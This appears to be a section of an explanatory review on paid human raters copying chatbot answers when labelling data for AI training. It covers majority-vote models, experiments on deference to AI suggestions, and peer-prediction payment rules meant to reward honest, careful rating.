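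Their model also shows how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers are in the minority 61% of the time. Some dissent is therefore normal in a good panel, and too little may be a sign that the advisers are not independent. In the five-rater example, copying reduces the share of three-to-two verdicts from 44% to 27%. Easy questions and differences in ability can also reduce dissent, so Sasahara and colleagues allow for these first and count only the remaining shortfall as evidence of dependence.

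A requester who suspects copying can put the same questions to the chatbot. A vote against the chatbot's answer cannot be a copy, so it deserves more weight than a vote that agrees. In the example, 15% of raters vote against the chatbot when it is right and 35% when it is wrong. With 101 raters, a requester who overrules the chatbot whenever at least 26 vote against it would be right about 99% of the time, compared with 70% under majority rule.

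The method does little for a panel of five, where overruling the chatbot on two dissenting votes raises accuracy only from 0.752 to 0.756. The requester also has to guess which chatbot the raters used and know roughly what share of the answers are copies. If the true share is 20% instead of 50%, the 26-vote rule is right only about 73% of the time, while a simple majority is right 97% of the time.

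### Voters who share an expert's opinion

The model treats copying as a fixed habit. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, tested how far people rely on a shared source when they want the group to be right. At the University of Edinburgh, committees of seven or fifteen people voted on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each member received a private signal that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw the same public signal, which was right 70% of the time. All members knew these figures, voted sixty times, and saw after each vote whether the committee had been right.

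The expert signal was more accurate than any one member's signal but less accurate than the committee's combined knowledge. If everyone follows their private signal, a committee of seven is right 80.0% of the time and a committee of fifteen 88.7%. In one equilibrium, the expert signal raises these figures slightly, to 80.3% and 88.8%. In that equilibrium, when the two signals disagree, members of the smaller committee follow the expert only 6% of the time, and members of the larger one less than 3%.

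The subjects sided with the expert far more often. When the signals disagreed, they followed the expert 65% of the time in committees of seven and 69% in committees of fifteen. Both rates are well above 0.23, the limit on copying in the shared-source model for raters who are right 65% of the time. As the model predicts, the committees of fifteen reached the expert's verdict every time, so they were right as often as the expert, 70.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for committees of fifteen without an expert. In committees of seven, the expert made no statistically significant difference.

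Most of the subjects seem to have underrated majority voting. Kawamura and Vlaseros asked 45 members of the larger committees whether they would rather have a computer cast all fifteen votes according to the private signals or the expert. Only 40% chose the private signals, although that option would be right far more often. Subjects who understood this, both for the expert and for a public signal that was right 60% of the time, followed their own signal in only 46% of disagreements, compared with 21% among the rest. They may have seen no point in following their own signal more often, because one member's vote changes nothing if everyone else follows the expert. Copying is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if all the members would prefer a more accurate committee.

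The subjects did take the shared signal's quality into account. When it was right only 60% of the time, less often than their own, they followed their own signal in 82% of disagreements. They also responded to how prominently the shared information was presented. They followed their own signal 60% of the time when the instructions mentioned the 70% odds once, instead of an expert signal appearing on every screen. Even then, 92% of the committee's verdicts matched the one the odds favoured.

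Unlike the experiment's subjects, paid raters usually don't know how accurate a chatbot is, and they have to ask it for an answer. But a chatbot also saves them effort, which the expert signal did not do for the subjects. The experiment gives no reason to expect that raters who care about the verdict will copy sparingly.

### People who judge with an AI's suggestion in view

Some requesters show raters an AI's answer and ask them to check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts.

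Majority voting would widen this gap. If five people checked each figure and missed errors independently, a majority would catch 96% of the misspelt numbers but only 18% of the errors of understanding. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the AI and how many they missed because the task was hard.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, so the amount of copying on a project may depend on whom the requester recruits.

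Other evidence suggests that people don't simply defer to AI. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences of judgments, in each of which eleven people decided in turn whether a news story was true. In two thirds of the sequences, an AI's prediction accompanied the story. The prediction was right 75% of the time and people's own first impressions about 52%, so someone who knew these figures should always have followed the AI. But the average person gave the prediction only half as much weight as their own impression, although a minority weighted it more heavily. Similarly, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, reviews evidence that people often overvalue their own estimates.

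The average person still gave the AI's prediction as much weight as the judgments of three or four earlier participants, or about six if they saw it before forming an impression. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its prediction reached the truth well under half the time. Participants could also see one another's judgments, which raters usually can't, so some of the agreement came from following earlier participants. A requester who wants to show raters an AI's answer should at least record each rater's own judgment first.

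AI advice may also sway raters who hold a firm view. In an experiment for *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs, one before and one after an AI's recommendation. People changed their beliefs more when the recommendation contradicted an extreme belief than when they had started out less sure. A large change doesn't necessarily reverse someone's answer, but if it often does, shared advice will remove some of the confident dissenters a panel needs to outvote a wrong source.

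Lu and colleagues find in simulations that giving different people different AI predictions keeps a crowd better informed. The shared-source model gives a similar result. Suppose half the answers are still copies, but copiers choose at random between two chatbots that are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. A panel of 101 raters is then right about 90% of the time, instead of 70% with one chatbot. Real chatbots learn from overlapping data and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

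### When the question is what people prefer

These calculations all assume that one answer is right. When the question is which of two jokes people prefer, a copied answer gives no information about the rater, however good the chatbot is.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer joke A, the chatbot picks B, and half the raters copy it. Only 30% of the answers then favour A, and a reward model trained on them would score B higher. If the chatbot picks A, 80% of the answers favour A. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to 60%.

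Let c be the fraction of raters who copied the chatbot's answer. If the requester knows that the chatbot picks B, dividing the observed share of answers for A by 1 − c gives the true share of raters who prefer A. But the result depends heavily on c. When 30% of the answers favour A, the true share is 50% if 40% of raters copied and 75% if 60% did. Even if c is known to be exactly half, a thousand answers with that same 30% for A measure the true share only as precisely as about 290 honest ones.

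Copying also makes groups look more alike than they are. If 80% of younger raters and 40% of older ones prefer joke A, and half of each group copies the same chatbot's answer, the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. A requester who wants to build a chatbot that suits different kinds of people would underestimate how much their preferences differ.

Copied ratings are a problem even when the chatbot usually predicts the majority's taste. They would look right on most questions, but they would be wrong where the chatbot mispredicts people's taste, which is where human ratings are most valuable.

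Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions change people's answers to questions of interpretation. They asked five people to label the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had chosen. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. If every label behaved alike, a copying rate of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 would produce these changes. That range is above the limit of 0.29 in the earlier example.

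The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them felt more confident in their answers. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. The majority found 19 excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with four without suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority's labels to test GPT-4, as a developer might. They scored it from 0 to 1 on how well its labels matched those of the majority. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both tests.

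## Payment rules for questions with no known answer

Gold questions reward effort only when the requester already knows some of the answers. A simple bonus for matching other raters needs no known answers, but it rewards raters for giving the answer they expect others to give. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid both problems. The rules pay raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, and aim to make careful, sincere answers the most profitable even though nobody knows the truth.

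Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that these payments aren't meant for people with a stake in the result, such as someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) explains that their method rewards people for reports that help predict what others report. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters most, on average, when they state the probability they really believe.

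According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the method builds that reasoning into the payment formula, so raters only have to give an opinion, not state any probabilities. Suppose again that one reply in twenty is harmful and that raters read replies correctly 70% of the time. A reply that looks harmful to one rater has a 34% chance of looking harmful to another, compared with 31% if it looks harmless to the first. The requester therefore treats a report of "harmful" as a forecast of 34% and a report of "harmless" as a forecast of 31%. The payment could be 1 − (x − f)², where f is the forecast, and x is 1 if a second rater reports "harmful" and 0 otherwise.

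Unlike a plain matching bonus, this rule pays a rater who finds the reply harmful more for reporting "harmful". But the two forecasts are so close that honesty adds only 0.0012 to the expected payment. If a rater could earn at most $10 on a comparison, lying would cost them about 1.2 cents on average.

The requester also has to know how common harmful replies are and how accurately raters read them. Even then, another equilibrium may pay more than honesty. Suppose half of all replies are harmful, so the two forecasts are 58% and 42%. Honest raters earn 0.756 on average. If they all report "harmful" without reading anything, each earns 0.824, and nobody gains by switching. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with two raters, one yes/no question and no other reports, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which the reports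 carry no information.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person both to give an answer and to predict how many others will give each answer. The rule pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because people tend to see their own impression as a sign that others share it. In the example with rare harmful replies, a rater who finds a reply harmful expects 34% of the others to agree but expects the average prediction to be only about 32%, so this rater expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted.

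The requester no longer needs to know the probabilities, and the equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly pays the most. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question, so it doesn't apply to rating work in which only one or a few people judge each pair of replies. A later version works with small groups, but pays most when everyone gives the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, and that asking for predictions makes the task more cumbersome.

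### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh noticed another gap in the earlier methods, which were mostly for people who already had an opinion, such as diners who had eaten at a restaurant. Raters form a judgment only because the task requires it, so the payment has to reward the work of judging as well as an honest report. A requester needs answers to several questions to tell whether two raters agree because both read carefully or because both always say "yes".

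Their rule works as follows for yes/no questions. Each rater answers several questions, at least one of which another rater also answers. The requester then picks a question that both answered and gives each of them a point if their answers match. Next, the requester takes one of the first rater's other answers and compares it with the second rater's answer to a different question. If those two answers match, each rater loses a point. Raters don't know in advance which questions the requester will use for which purpose. On average, each rater's score is

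$$\Pr(\text{match on the same question}) - \Pr(\text{match on different questions})$$

Two raters who always say "yes" match every time, whether on the same question or on different questions, so they score zero. Two raters who toss coins match half the time in both cases and also score zero. Suppose two honest raters are each right 70% of the time and "yes" and "no" are equally common. They match on the same question with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and on different questions with probability 0.50, so their score is the difference, 0.08.

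The rule also works in the example with rare harmful replies, and the requester no longer has to know how rare they are. Overall, 32% of replies look harmful to a given rater. A rater who finds a reply harmful and says so has a 0.344 probability of matching another rater's answer about that reply and a 0.32 probability of matching another rater's answer to a different question. The expected score is the difference, 0.024. Answering "harmless" would give 0.656 − 0.68, or −0.024.

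Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if raters differ in ability. If two raters are right with probabilities p and q, and a share π of the true answers are "yes", each scores on average

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The score is zero if either rater guesses, and it shrinks as one answer becomes rare. In the earlier pay example, reading carefully instead of glancing costs a rater 15 cents' worth of time per comparison. With balanced answers and p = q = 0.7, a point must be worth at least $1.88 to cover this. If only one reply in twenty is harmful, the minimum rises to nearly $10. Peer prediction is therefore expensive for finding rare problems, a common reason for hiring raters.

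### Scales with more than two answers

Rewarding only exact matches can lead raters to merge different grades when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose raters grade replies from one to five. A rater who thinks a reply deserves a one has reason to expect more ones and twos than usual from other raters. If only identical grades count, raters can all earn more by reporting "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. The requester then can't tell ones from twos, even though the raters could.

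Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule called correlated agreement, which also counts different answers as a match if they tend to occur together on the same question. For each pair of answers i and j, the requester calculates

$$\Delta_{ij} = \Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ on the same question}) - \Pr(i)\Pr(j)$$

and treats i and j as matching whenever this is positive. The points then work as before. Since a one and a two already match, raters gain nothing by merging them. No way of answering pays more than honesty, and any answers that ignore the question score zero on average. Some dishonest answers can still pay the same as honest ones. If "ape" and "monkey" match the same set of answers, for example, a rater can swap them freely.

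The problem with exact matches is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave to one another's work, on 104 questions with up to five possible grades. Counting exact matches would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. A developer who collects scores from one to seven, as OpenAI reportedly does on Project Lily, would probably need the more flexible rule.

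The requester can estimate which answers tend to occur together from the raters' own reports, using half of the questions to score the other half. The number of questions the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a seven-point scale would need about 43 times as many questions as a yes/no scale.

### When raters share a chatbot

Correlated agreement rewards raters for agreeing on a question more often than they would by chance, whatever the cause. Two raters who copy the same chatbot agree on every question. If the chatbot answers "yes" half the time, one rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question only half the time, so they score 0.50, over six times what honest raters score. At $1.88 a point, each copier would make 94 cents per comparison, and each honest rater 15 cents.

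Copying can pay even if everyone else is honest. A rater who copies a chatbot that is right 70% of the time matches an honest rater as often as another honest rater would, and so earns the same score of 0.08 with far less effort. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the copier scores 0.16. Introducing this rule today without further checks might therefore increase copying.

Chatbots make an older weakness much easier to exploit. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2016 objection by Gao and others that raters may do better by coordinating on an unintended source than by answering honestly. For example, raters who all choose the longer reply also score 0.50 if the longer reply appears equally often in each position. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use the term "cheap signal" for such a source, which takes little effort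 to use and can be shared by many raters.

A proposed remedy applies when the requester can also obtain the low-effort signal. The requester asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer. As before, the rule rewards matches on the same question and subtracts matches on different questions, but now the different questions must come from the same group. Among the questions where the chatbot said "yes", two raters who copied it always say "yes", so they match on different questions as often as on the same one and score zero.

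Honest raters still score above zero because they sometimes see what the chatbot missed. Suppose the chatbot is right 70% of the time. Where it says "yes", an honest rater also says "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Two honest raters' answers to two different questions where the chatbot says "yes" match with probability 0.58² + 0.42², or 0.513. Their answers to the same question match with probability 0.58, as before, so their score is the difference, 0.067. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question.

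| What two raters do | Correlated agreement, chatbot right 70% | Conditioned on the chatbot, right 70% | Correlated agreement, chatbot right 90% | Conditioned on the chatbot, right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.08 | 0.029 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies, one judges honestly | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

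As the chatbot gets better, an honest rater can add less and the reward for honesty shrinks. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, each point would have to pay $5.21 to make careful reading worthwhile.

The same method works for other shortcuts that a requester can measure. To stop raters from always choosing the longer reply, the requester would compare only pairs in which the longer reply is in the same position. But controlling for each extra shortcut divides the questions into smaller groups, which makes the scores less reliable.

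Real chatbots sometimes change their answers, which can let copiers outscore honest raters. Suppose that a chatbot departs from its usual answer one time in ten, and that the requester and both copiers each ask it separately. The two copiers then agree with each other on 82% of questions, partly on answers that the requester's own copy doesn't predict. They score 0.115, compared with 0.067 for honest raters. In this example, copiers score higher than honest raters once the chatbot departs from its usual answer more than about 4% of the time.

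### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real ratings. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt, rated on a five-point scale by people recruited through Prolific.

Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a chatbot's answer to every question, while others answered at random or gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The share of each kind varied between 0 and 20%. The researchers then measured the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring would give 0.5.

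On the preference data, with cheaters who copied GPT-4, the conditioned rule scored 0.85. Ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.70, as did counting only matches that differed from the chatbot's answer. Counting all matches scored 0.65, and a 1979 statistical method that estimates each rater's error rates and the true answers together scored 0.68. In the worst tenth of trials, the conditioned rule stayed at about 0.77, while every alternative fell to 0.45 or below and so tended to rank cheaters above real workers.

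These are the most favourable results on the preference data. When the cheaters copied one of the other four chatbots, the 1979 method did as well or better. It reached 0.96 with GPT-3.5 and 0.97 with Phi, a small Microsoft model, compared with 0.91 and 0.93 for the conditioned rule. On the comments, the conditioned rule usually came first, though often by a small margin when the cheaters copied GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method is the most robust overall. Robustness matters to a requester who doesn't know how raters are cheating.

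A score of 0.85 is too low to justify automatic dismissals. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 80% of copiers also removes about 27% of honest raters. In a pool of 100 raters with ten copiers, the requester would dismiss eight copiers and 24 honest raters. The original workers may have included some real cheaters, so the true error rate could be lower.

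A requester could discard ratings without punishing anyone, which might be enough for a majority verdict. Suppose 20% of raters copy a chatbot and the rest judge replies correctly 60% of the time. That is above the 17% limit for such raters, so a large panel would follow the chatbot even where it is wrong. If the cut-off worked equally well here, copiers would make up only about 6% of the remaining raters, and the honest majority would outvote them.

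### What the tests found about the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two strong assumptions, honesty pays better than any kind of cheating, to within a small error. The first is that a copier's answer adds almost no information about the truth beyond what the requester's own chatbot answer provides. The second is that two copiers' answers are nearly independent, given the requester's chatbot answer and the truth. To test these assumptions, they had each of five chatbots answer every question three times, once for the requester and once for each of two copiers. Both assumptions generally failed, even when all three answers came from the same chatbot.

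A weaker assumption is enough to deal with simple cheating, in which a rater judges some questions honestly and guesses or copies on the rest. The assumption is that, after allowing for the requester's chatbot, honest raters' answers have more in common with each other than copied answers have with each other or with honest ones. When the requester and the copiers used the same model, this held in every case except GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two GPT-4 copies scored 0.256 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of what two sets of answers share, and two human raters scored 0.225.

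The conditioned rule also had its biggest advantage as a detector in this case, probably because at most a fifth of the simulated raters copied GPT-4, so a copier's answers were usually compared with a real worker's. If most raters copied GPT-4, copying could pay better than honest work, and a payment rule has to work in that situation too.

More complicated cheating also gets around the rule. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which raters who answer "yes" if either they or the chatbot would say "yes" score higher than honest ones. A rater worried about missing harmful content could easily do this without malice, flagging a reply if either they or a chatbot finds a problem, though Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as impractical and more like malice than laziness. The weaker assumption doesn't cover this behavior.

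The requester must also ask the same chatbot as the copiers. When the models differed, the copiers' answers often had much more in common with human raters' answers than the requester's sample could account for. If the copiers could have used any of several models, the requester can calculate the score for each and use the lowest, since an honest rater should do well on all of them. Asking the chatbot about half of the questions was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If every copier used a different chatbot, the older methods would work well, because the copiers would agree less with one another.

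The five chatbots were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. Far more capable ones have since replaced them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong raters if chatbots became much better judges than people. Then any agreement among human raters that the chatbot's answer doesn't explain might be mostly shared mistakes. The method was designed for questions of preference or taste, where people's own judgments are the standard.

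### How people respond to the payments

Real raters can react to the scoring rule, unlike Zhang and colleagues' simulated cheaters, but there is little evidence about how they do. Shnayder and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Gao and others as "compelling evidence" that having several equilibria matters in practice. In another 2014 experiment, by Faltings and others, equilibria in which answers carry no information did not appear to be a problem. But participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one without effort. Raters who choose between two replies could coordinate much more easily.

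Correlated agreement reduces this risk by paying nothing for constant answers. Shnayder and others simulated people who gradually switch to better-paid strategies, and found that honesty was much more stable under rules that pay more for honesty than for the alternatives. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if raters have a small chance of being paired with a trusted rater, who always reports honestly and is right more than half the time. Raters don't need to know who the trusted rater is, so a requester could mix in a few staff members, though the result doesn't account for chatbots.

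Raters usually know more than they can report, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this undermines these payment rules. When raters must say "good" or "bad", their impressions still vary by degree, and the requester wants them to say "good" above some threshold. Earlier models assume that each impression is simply good or bad.

In their example, each rater's impression is a number centred on zero that combines something all the raters see with the rater's own error, and the two parts vary equally. The requester pays for simple agreement and asks raters to say "good" when their impression is above 0.1. A rater whose impression is 0.11 expects only about 48% of the others to be above 0.1, so "bad" is the more profitable answer. Once the raters closest to the threshold switch, the threshold in use rises to perhaps 0.13, and the next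 raters have the same reason to switch, until everyone says "bad" about everything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stops this slide, but it often leaves only one threshold at which raters are content to stay, and the requester can't choose it. In the same example, that threshold is zero, so raters would end up calling half of the replies good even if the requester wanted the label only for the best tenth. Frongillo and colleagues found similar limits in other rules, including correlated agreement. They suggest asking for a finer answer, such as low, medium or high, paying for it by correlated agreement, and converting it into a yes or no afterwards. This gives the requester more thresholds to choose from.

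Luck is also a problem when raters make few comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, an honest rater who is right 70% of the time scores 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A rater who guesses averages zero, with a similar standard deviation, and outscores the honest rater about one time in five. Over 1,000 comparisons, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The proofs assume that raters care about their average pay and that every point is worth the same. Platforms often use a cut-off instead. Suppose a platform drops everyone whose total after 100 comparisons is below zero. About 11% of honest raters would be dropped, while raters who all said "yes" to everything would score exactly zero and stay. Raising the cut-off to one point would remove the raters who always said "yes", but about 14% of honest raters would then be dropped.

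Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard, under which honest raters are at least as likely as anyone else to reach any given score. Honesty would then also be the best policy when pay depends on reaching a cut-off score. They find that no existing rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they offer a new rule that does so for yes/no questions.

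### Whether AI developers use these rules

It is unclear whether any AI developer pays raters by peer prediction. The published accounts of pay at OpenAI, Outlier and Google's contractors describe no such rule, but developers reveal little about how they score raters. The screening of InstructGPT's raters, which Coyne describes, used the researchers' own rankings as the known answers, so it was not peer prediction.

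*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, both to score their answers and to train them to be more truthful. It identifies the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs as the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. That result might also help with human raters, who start with different beliefs too.

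A developer that has some gold questions could test these rules on people. It could pay half its raters a flat rate and the other half by the conditioned rule, and mix in gold questions that affect nobody's pay. If the second group did better on those questions, especially the ones that popular chatbots get wrong, the payments would be encouraging raters to judge for themselves.
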